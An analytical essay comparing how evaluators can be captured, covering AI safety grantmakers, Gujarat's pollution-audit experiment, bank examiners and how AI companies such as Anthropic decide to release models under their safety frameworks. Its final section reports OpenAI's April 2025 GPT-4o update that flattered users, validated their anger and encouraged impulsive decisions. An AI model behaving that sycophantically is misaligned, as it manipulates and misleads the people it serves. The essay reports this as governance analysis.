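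The evaluators also work in the field they fund. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a Recommender in 2025, when the institute was in line for $1.6 million. Recommenders can't fund an organisation if they have a conflict of interest, but their colleagues can. Only $46,000 of the money came from the group of six that included Soares, and the figures don't show favouritism. Still, the case of the Swedish fellowship committee suggests that even when a member abstains, colleagues may favour an applicant with ties to that member.

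### A rejected applicant's argument

In June 2025, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, published a long critique of these four funders and a fifth, Macroscopic Ventures. All five had declined to fund the organisation, and it had stopped operating because it couldn't pay its staff. The author had an obvious grievance, but had also spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services.

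The argument for rubrics starts from the claim that the funders don't apply written criteria. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised the organisation's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes", and gave no score or benchmark. It did publish six considerations for such grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but the author could connect at most three of them to the letter. Longview gave no specific criticism in its letter. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no functional fund in the world had "formalized grantmaking criteria", which is hard to reconcile with NIH's practice or with the scoring sheets the author cited from several foundations.

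The letters show that applicants couldn't see how funders had judged them. They are weaker evidence about how funders evaluated applications internally, since Townsend had seen the written template that Longview's staff use. The claim is right that funders don't use weighted, published scores, but it goes too far if it means that they write nothing down.

The critique also reports a search of the LinkedIn profiles and biographies of the funders' AI safety staff, which found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Longview's nuclear programme did have someone with ten years' experience at the Carnegie Corporation. The AI safety staff's lack of such experience matters only if traditional foundations choose grants better, and the critique supports that with testimonials from those foundations' staff, not results. NIH has a great deal of experience, but its panels still have trouble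 ranking good applications.

The third premise is that grantmakers can't learn from their mistakes. A malaria funder can check whether malaria fell where it spent money. Someone who funds a paper on AI policy can count citations, but those are weak evidence of whether the paper made a catastrophe less likely. Townsend also found few direct feedback loops in the field. Coefficient Giving's team leader says one of the team's strengths is that it has watched grantees for a decade, with access to private information about them. Staff can learn this way whether a founder delivers the promised work, but not whether that work was worth funding.

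The author concludes from these premises that nothing stops grantmakers from favouring what they find familiar. By the author's count, US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and the funders' own teams have four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. The similar ratios are some evidence of this, but funders may simply believe that research is more useful. Open Philanthropy's letter gave another reason: US tax law treats donations to lobbying organisations less favourably, so money for them is scarcer. One commenter agreed that the movement's funders were too attached to political neutrality, but offered no solution.

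### What the proposed rubric would do

Under the proposal, each funder would publish its criteria, assign points to each, and state what an applicant must do to earn them. The model is the competitions for homelessness funding that the author's former employer ran for about 30 US counties under federal rules. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever was harder to count, and everybody could see the scores and the ranking.

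A grantmaker could still overrule the total score, but would have to write down why. This answers the objection that rubrics are too rigid for unusual projects. Records of these exceptions would also be useful data, since the studies of bail judges and recruiters both depended on comparing recommendations with what people did.

The author estimates that a funder giving $100 million a year could pay for this work with about half a percent of its grants. Cost is therefore a poor reason for Coefficient Giving to reject rubrics, at least where applications resemble one another, as they do for stipends for people moving into AI safety research. A search for someone to found a new kind of auditing organisation may have three candidates and never happen again, so a detailed rubric for it would be of little use.

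More seriously, the third premise also counts against the rubric. If grantmakers can't learn from outcomes which projects work, they can't learn which criteria deserve the most points either. An inspector can count the beds in a shelter, and beds are what the funder wanted. For an AI policy group, the author suggests counting measures such as meetings, papers or laws per dollar, but no one knows how much any of these reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

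Suppose a funder rates a research group 9 out of 10 for the quality of its analysis and 3 for political influence, and rates an advocacy group 4 and 9. If analysis carries 70% of the weight and influence 30%, the research group wins 7.2 to 5.5. With the weights reversed, the advocacy group wins 7.5 to 4.8. A team of researchers that prefers research could therefore build that preference into the weights, and applying the rubric consistently would not remove it.

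But a rubric would put the preference on paper, where an advocate could object to it. The author gives the example of a disability charity whose rubric awarded five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project was needed. Outsiders could criticise that choice only because the charity had published the rubric. A rubric can also make scores less noisy.

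One grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested a common unit, the "micro-doom", meaning a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. By 2025 the same person had decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment. The critique's author replied that even a rough number, with honest error bars, should be better than none. That seems plausible for comparing grants that differ a hundredfold, but each number may rest on too many guesses to distinguish grants that differ by half.

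### What a form can't tell a funder

Supporters of personal networks argue that an introduction gives information about someone that an application leaves out. Karnofsky concluded from hiring that the only good way to evaluate people was to work with them for a long time. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* (2026), an individual grantmaker prefers people already seen doing good work to people with good applications. Research on employee referrals partly supports this. A colleague's honest opinion may also be more useful now that AI can polish any application.

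A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022) who defended the big funders compared the best experts to chess grandmasters. A weak player can't follow a grandmaster's reasoning even if the grandmaster explains every move, the commenter argued, so asking experts to justify themselves to everyone would waste their knowledge. But chess players earn their ratings over thousands of games with clear results. Grantmakers have no such record, so outsiders can't tell which of them are the best.

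The most direct evidence for networks comes from the FTX Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed in 2022. The fund ran an open call for applications and a regranting programme, which gave chosen individuals budgets to make grants themselves. It reported better results from the regrantors than from the open call. It had advertised the open call widely, hoping to hear from people it didn't know, such as technology founders, but most of the applications that interested its staff came from people already in effective altruism or working on the fund's topics. An effective altruist who had criticised the movement's reliance on personal connections accepted this as evidence against that criticism.

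The fund's comparison is fairly weak evidence, because the staff who chose the regrantors also decided which results were better. If the staff and the regrantors shared the same tastes, the staff would have preferred the regrantors' grants even if they were no better. The fund also reported within months, long before most projects could have achieved anything. It did find that advertising widely brought in few strangers whose ideas it liked. The other strangers may have had poor ideas, or the staff may have failed to recognise good ideas from unfamiliar people.

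A fairer comparison would mix grants from both sources, remove the names and any sign of who had recommended each grant, and ask assessors from outside effective altruism to judge what each project had produced after two or three years. The assessors would not be judging their friends' work, but they would still be judging papers and organisations rather than whether the projects had helped prevent a catastrophe.

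Funders also worry that applicants will chase published targets (Goodhart's law). One funder told the critique's author that if advocates earned points for meetings with Congress, they would arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior staff. The author proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well. Published criteria can still work when the easiest way to meet them is to do what they are meant to encourage. Restaurants, for example, know what is on a food inspector's checklist, and the easiest way for them to pass is to wash the dishes.

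That comparison works for requirements that an inspector can see and that directly make food safer. The quality of a meeting is a matter of opinion, so scoring it brings back the personal judgment that the points were supposed to limit. The author argues more convincingly that gaming a five-page rubric is rarely worth the trouble for a million-dollar grant, especially if the grantmaker can overrule the result. Applicants can also game a network by moving to the right city and befriending the right people, which takes far more time than padding a form.

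### Several funders with one set of friends

*Issues with centralised grantmaking* raised a different objection, that funders in one network miss the same projects. It gave the example of two antivirus programs that each catch 90% of viruses. If they catch the same 90%, the second adds nothing. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first misses, and together they catch 99%. Grantmakers who all ask whether anyone they know can vouch for an applicant are like the programs that catch the same viruses, so consulting more of them won't remove a bias they share.

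Other readers replied that independence has a drawback, known as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. Suppose a harmful project has a 10% chance of fooling each funder. If ten independent funders consider it, the chance that at least one backs it is about 65%. One commenter suggested having a central team screen out dangerous projects and letting many different funders choose among the rest. This seems sensible, since a wasted stipend does little damage compared with, say, research that helps someone build a weapon.

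The field has more funders than it did in 2022, but they overlap considerably. Oliver Habryka launched the platform Lightcone Commons in July 2026, expecting it to distribute $15–25 million in its first round, mostly from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and a related fund. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) listed seven confirmed evaluators, of whom two had been SFF Recommenders the year before and two others had managed the Long-Term Future Fund. An applicant whom these people had already turned down would get fewer fresh opinions than the number of funders suggests.

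### Trusting the donor

Effective altruists trusted their donors as well as their grantmakers. In spring 2022, the reader who compared experts to chess masters also argued that the movement's money was a sign that its grantmaking systems worked, because the donors seemed competent and had set up those systems deliberately. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund* describes the collapse as a cautionary example of what can happen when a field's funding is too concentrated.

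FTX's collapse showed that a donor's wealth and apparent competence were poor evidence of honesty. It is a weak argument for scoring applicants, though, because even a perfect grant rubric would not have shown the Future Fund's staff where the money came from, whereas an audit of FTX's accounts might have. Grantees could have protected themselves by raising money from several unconnected donors, as some now try to do. According to Coefficient Giving's team leader, good organisations can still have funding gaps partly because they want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.

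### More openness, but few rubrics

Funders have changed considerably since the critique, mostly without adopting its proposal. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its head, Caleb Parikh, explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that its record mostly reflected particular people's judgment, and that a new team shouldn't inherit a reputation it hadn't earned. This is an unusually candid acknowledgment that donors to a trust network are paying for the judgment of particular people. The old managers will still oversee the granting of up to three quarters of the remaining money.

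The rest is a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the new team promised full-time staff, applications open to anyone at any time, and quarterly public reports explaining a sample of its grants. It didn't announce a points system. The director of EA Funds, which runs the new fund, came from a research organisation that works on global poverty, which partly addresses the complaint about insularity. Giving What We Can says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it hasn't yet evaluated the new fund.

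Lightcone Commons still relies on personal trust but makes it more explicit. Each donor ranks evaluators by how much to rely on them, and donors who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If a donor with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000 and a donor with $1 million would give it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 three to one and the second donor pays the last $50,000, so each gives $75,000. Evaluators don't have to follow a rubric or explain their rankings, but Habryka expects donors to rely less on those who don't explain them.

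Donors on the platform can therefore compare evaluators' reasoning before they commit money, which few could do previously. Even the most open setting for an evaluation hides it from applicants. Donors also can't block each other's grants, so the platform offers little protection against the unilateralist's curse.

Other reforms come closer to what the critique asked for. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers continue to make grants, lists its criteria, though without weights (*Our grantmaking process*). Coefficient Giving has published a list of projects it wants someone to start (*Navigating Transformative AI*). On a new site, grantmaking.ai, experts and the public can comment on applications (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*).

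Relying on trusted people also limits how fast a funder can grow. Coefficient Giving's team leader wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for SFF found this puzzling, since SFF's temporary evaluators move millions after a month or two of work. The team leader replied that finding founders takes far more time than answering applications, and that recent graduates had done well in the job. Another reader noted that the graduates named had all attended Harvard or Oxford. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes work on a course to train more grantmakers, which could widen the pool if it takes people nobody in the network knows.

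## Which is easier to capture, a relationship or an audit?

Critics of AI safety funders want written criteria partly because they fear that grantmakers favour people they know. But the people being evaluated can influence a written procedure too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just inside the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. Bank examiners in New York didn't work for the banks they supervised, but some came to defer to the bankers they saw every day. Who picks the evaluator, who pays them, and whether anyone repeats the measurement seem to matter more than whether the evaluator uses judgment or a written procedure.

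### Friends, jobs, fees and rulebooks

Friendship threatens trust networks more than explicit procedures. An evaluator who likes an applicant may read a weak case generously without noticing, and an outsider has nothing to compare the impression with. Patronage has the same weakness, as shown by the colonial governors who raised less revenue under a friendly minister. Under an explicit procedure, an evaluator who wants to favour a friend usually has to change a score or a reading, which leaves evidence.

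The hope of a future job can influence both kinds of evaluator. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, even though examiners apply legal tests and leave a long written record. The procedure did not remove the temptation, but it made the pattern possible to detect. Detecting the same bias in someone who approves projects on intuition would be much harder.

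Being paid by the evaluated party is mostly a risk for audits, because the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. Credit ratings carry the same risk, since companies often buy their own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

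An evaluator who depends on insiders for access and explanations also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. This is a bigger problem for evaluators who rely on close relationships than for auditors with a fixed list of measurements to take.

Explicit procedures can be captured through whoever writes the standard, a weakness that trust networks mostly avoid. If an industry persuades a regulator to set a limit slightly above what its factories already emit, every factory can pass an honest audit without changing anything.

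### Auditors hired by the polluters

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visited each plant in the experiment three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court added several safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But the plant still chose the auditor and paid the fee. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees ($800). An auditor who took all the required samples for the average fee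 would have lost money.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers assigned each plant in this group an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

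In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the most accurate half got 52,500. This kept average pay at 45,000 rupees.

Back-checks can deter cheating even if they are fairly rare. If each faked audit has an independent one-in-five chance of being back-checked, an auditor who fakes ten audits has an 89% chance that at least one will be checked.

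Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants that were still under the ordinary rules, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. True emissions did not cluster just below the limit, as they should have if industry had captured the standard itself, so the problem was false reporting.

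| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checked particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it at random than at plants that had hired it. The firms' honesty therefore depended a great deal on whom they were working for, and the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved with a client can't be impartial. The experiment suggests that better incentives can help, though it also loosened the ties between auditors and plants.

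Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found readings more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

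Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers argue that the changes depended on each other. An auditor could take higher pay and still misreport if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would be less effective if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

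### Inspectors who chose where to look

The board also employed its own inspectors, and the same economists ran a second experiment on inspections at the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether plants would pollute less if the board inspected them more often. Half of the 960 plants, which included the 473 from the audit experiment, kept the usual number of inspections, and the other half received about twice as many. Officials normally chose which plants to visit, but the researchers required the board to assign the extra visits at random.

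An inspection could start a long dispute. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) describes a plant that the board inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment within weeks. The board inspected the plant twice more, evidently found the new equipment inadequate and ordered the plant to close again in May. It lifted the order in June, after the plant changed its production process.

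The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants were getting extra visits, and they treated the two groups similarly. Even so, doubling inspections increased compliance only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits officials chose themselves. Because the board saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, many of the extra visits gave plants little reason to change.

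Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the board chose its targets. They estimated that half the plants would receive less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Discretion did much better here than in the bail study, in which most judges did worse than random release. Inspectors may have had an advantage over the judges because they could return to the same plant and measure its pollution again. Random choice is also about the weakest rule a regulator could adopt. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* estimates that the US workplace safety agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the sites it inspects, at no extra cost, if it used a statistical model to choose them. Nobody has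 tested whether such a model would beat Gujarat's officials, who succeeded despite having poor information about pollution.

The two experiments tested discretion over different things, so their results don't conflict. The inspectors could decide where to look, based on a plant's history, complaints from neighbours or a suspicion they couldn't fully explain. The auditors had discretion over what to report, which they should never have had, since a pollution reading shouldn't depend on who takes it. The auditors also worked for the plants, while the inspectors worked for the board. Honest audits should make the inspectors' discretion more valuable by giving them a better idea of which plants to visit.

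Discretion over targets can still be captured. An official could leave a friend's factory off the list, and nobody might notice, because many plants are inspected less than once a year. The experiment shows that officials chose well on average, but it doesn't rule out individual favours. Reserving a small share of inspections for random visits would make such favours riskier and take little away from the rest of the programme.

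### Examiners who work inside the bank

Resident bank examiners have a much closer relationship with the organisations they judge. They are supervisors assigned full time to one large bank, often with desks in its offices. They read internal risk reports, question managers and follow how the bank makes its money. Evaluators embedded in AI companies have since been compared to them. Examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, but there are far more than anyone can read, so they still need bankers to tell them which ones matter.

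In late spring 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what its supervisors had missed. The New York Fed is the branch of the US central bank that oversees many of Wall Street's largest firms. Beim (2014) described the assignment to a Senate committee.

According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, Beim's confidential report described examiners who needed bankers' goodwill to do their work and often thought avoiding confrontation would help. Many people at the New York Fed thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks and been slow to press them about problems.

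One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that Beim said senior officers asked him to remove it but gave no argument for doing so, and that he refused.

Examiners could become deferential without taking bribes or hoping for jobs at the bank. An examiner who challenged the bankers might have found it harder to get explanations the next day, so the relationship that provided the soft information also discouraged the examiner from acting on it.

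The report is limited evidence about closeness because it relied heavily on what staff said after a crisis that supervisors elsewhere had also failed to prevent, and it did not compare resident examiners with more distant ones. Beim also considered the New York Fed's own culture too cautious to respond quickly. Examiners might have had trouble challenging a bank because their own managers discouraged disagreement, and moving the examiners out of the bank's offices would not have solved that.

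Complaints continued after the crisis. At a 2014 hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a U.S. Senate committee discussed former employees' reports about the New York Fed's examination teams. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner, had secretly recorded meetings and said managers pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision.

### What a new examiner sees

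Regulators often rotate examiners to stop them getting too close to the firms they examine. US banks with state charters provide a useful test, since state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a fixed schedule. Both use the same written criteria and grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5. Because the schedule is fixed, a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient examiner.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same banks under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge.

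Disagreement alone doesn't show which examiner is right, but later outcomes offer some evidence. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. Weak local economies could explain part of this. State examiners seem to have given more weight to local economic conditions, and some had fewer resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

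This leniency is hard to classify. A state official who goes easy on a bank so that local businesses can keep borrowing may be serving the public, or may have come to see the public interest as the bank does. Alternating between two agencies revealed the difference between them. In either case, rotating examiners within the state agency wouldn't have removed that difference, because the replacements would have had the same priorities.

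A new inspector can find more problems even when nobody has captured the old one. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee studied Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. They ruled out capture as the cause. Inspectors paid more attention on their first visit, and restaurants learned which violations their usual inspector cared about and concentrated on those.

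However, rotation does little if the party being evaluated picks the replacement. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but a plant could replace one lenient firm with another.

Rotation also means that examiners know less about the banks they supervise. If an examiner needs six months to understand a bank, informed supervision can fill only three quarters of a two-year posting, compared with nine tenths of a five-year one. The bankers who deal with the examiner may have worked there for decades. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a complicated client's books, even though they favour having someone other than the client choose the auditor.

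Keeping supervisors at a distance can also do harm. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied banks whose regulator had closed the nearby field office that supervised them. Compared with similar banks, these banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail. Local supervisors had apparently been restraining them, despite any risk of capture from being close. The case for rotation is therefore strongest where a newcomer can learn the job quickly, as in inspecting restaurant kitchens. At a large bank, a regulator could keep some experienced examiners in place and regularly bring in a team from another agency to grade the bank independently.

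### Audits that check the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a broader objection to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems for controlling its work and spend less time on the work itself. A hospital, for example, can show an auditor a complaints policy, a trained complaints officer and a complete file of meetings while its patients receive poor care. Organisations learn to produce the records auditors want, and when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, the usual response is to demand more audits.

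The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related argument in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that targets and detailed reporting requirements take professionals away from their real work, and that officials often choose indicators because they are easy to measure. Professionals are supposed to become more accountable to the public but in practice answer mainly to regulators and funders. O'Neill still wanted professionals to be held to account, but by people with enough time, experience and independence to judge the work itself and report on it.

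Gujarat's old audit system fits Power's description well. Certified teams satisfied the procedure by filing reports in a standard format, but the usual price was too low to cover the required samples. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use, so it learned little from them about the pollution, and its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board wasn't following up on the reports.

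But the experiment also suggests an answer to Power. The reformed auditors still filled in the same kind of report, but the reports became much more accurate once plants lost control of the auditor and engineers did back-checks, repeating some of the smoke and wastewater measurements themselves. An audit can be worth having if someone independent checks part of the underlying activity and the auditor loses money or work for getting it wrong.

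This reply is strongest where a second measurement is possible. An engineer can sample a factory's wastewater again ten days later, but there is no similarly quick way to check whether a research grant was wise or a university course changed how its students think. In those cases, O'Neill's experienced judges may be the best check available, despite the risks of friendship and shared taste. Duflo and colleagues also warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years.

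India has since adopted part of the Gujarat reform nationally. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require registered environmental auditors to be randomly assigned to projects. However, the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among the auditors' duties, which seems to let a company choose its own auditor. They leave fees to later guidelines. They also require an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeating any measurements.

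Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine auditors' credibility. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's is final. An auditor who thinks the official is protecting a polluter can't simply publish the readings, because unauthorised disclosure of project information is professional misconduct under the rules.

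## How do AI companies decide that a model may be released?

In Gujarat the regulator enforced the pollution limits, and outside auditors, though hired by the factories, took the measurements. An AI company writes its own limits, runs most of the tests itself and decides whether its model has passed. It publishes the limits in a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each level requires. These frameworks leave much to judgment, and at Anthropic staff opinion became more important in 2026 as the company's models became too capable for its tests.

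### From tests to a decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long report that accompanied the model, explains how the company decided to release it.

Three teams tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or do AI research on its own. They tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safety training, because safety training can make a model refuse questions about viruses even when it is capable of answering them. They used the best score from any version as the result.

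The teams then compared the results with thresholds set in advance. One was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing a threshold would have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the next thresholds and kept its existing safeguards, which include security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

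A separate internal team criticised the testers' report. The report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy), who made the decision together.

People used judgment at every step. The testers had to choose tasks that represent a dangerous ability and decide how hard to push the model. On one task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard version, so a tester who used only the standard version would have underestimated the model. Someone then had to decide whether a score close to a threshold counted as crossing it, and whether the safeguards would withstand people trying to get around them.

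A company can also release a model to only some people. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos, but Anthropic vets them first, so part of the safety decision is whom to trust.

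### Who has the last word

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. They must report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already about as dangerous.

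The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns the review to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides. The board can reverse the decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires the "appropriate governance function" to find the safety argument adequate before a model that has reached a critical capability level becomes generally available. The framework names no individual, so an outsider who disagrees with a release can't tell who is responsible for it, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI they can.

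### "As appropriate"

Most companies are vague about important decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

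Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" with no measurable definition. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

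This leaves discretion at each stage of a release. The staff who run the tests may also have to decide what "severe" means, and a manager can, without breaking any rule, decide that a pause isn't "appropriate".

Stelling and colleagues accept that some vagueness may be practical when the science is so uncertain. Companies may also have a legal motive to be vague, because California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate.

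The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly, and a company could score well by promising measures that turn out not to work. The study also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's original framework dates from September 2023. Its main promise, as worded in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

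Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that promise in February 2026. The policy now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a powerful state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its important development work, and publish what it finds.

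Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why the benefits justify the risk. A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that aren't binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had described its highest standard of security against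 model theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, but every company can make the same argument. If each decides that its own model adds little risk because its rivals' models are just as dangerous, they can all release their models while the total risk rises. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

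The policy has some protection against this. It requires the board and the Trust to approve such arguments. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is that far ahead.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, raised two other objections in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself, and competitors might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, though, GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about what it could do than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

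The rewrite also weakens one original purpose of these policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that a company would work harder on safeguards if, under its own policy, training the next model without them counted as unsafe. Anthropic reports that this worked for its current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. A public goal that the company can miss and then explain probably creates less pressure.

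Outsiders can now read more about Anthropic's reasoning but have fewer firm promises to check it against. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and if the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review.

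### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

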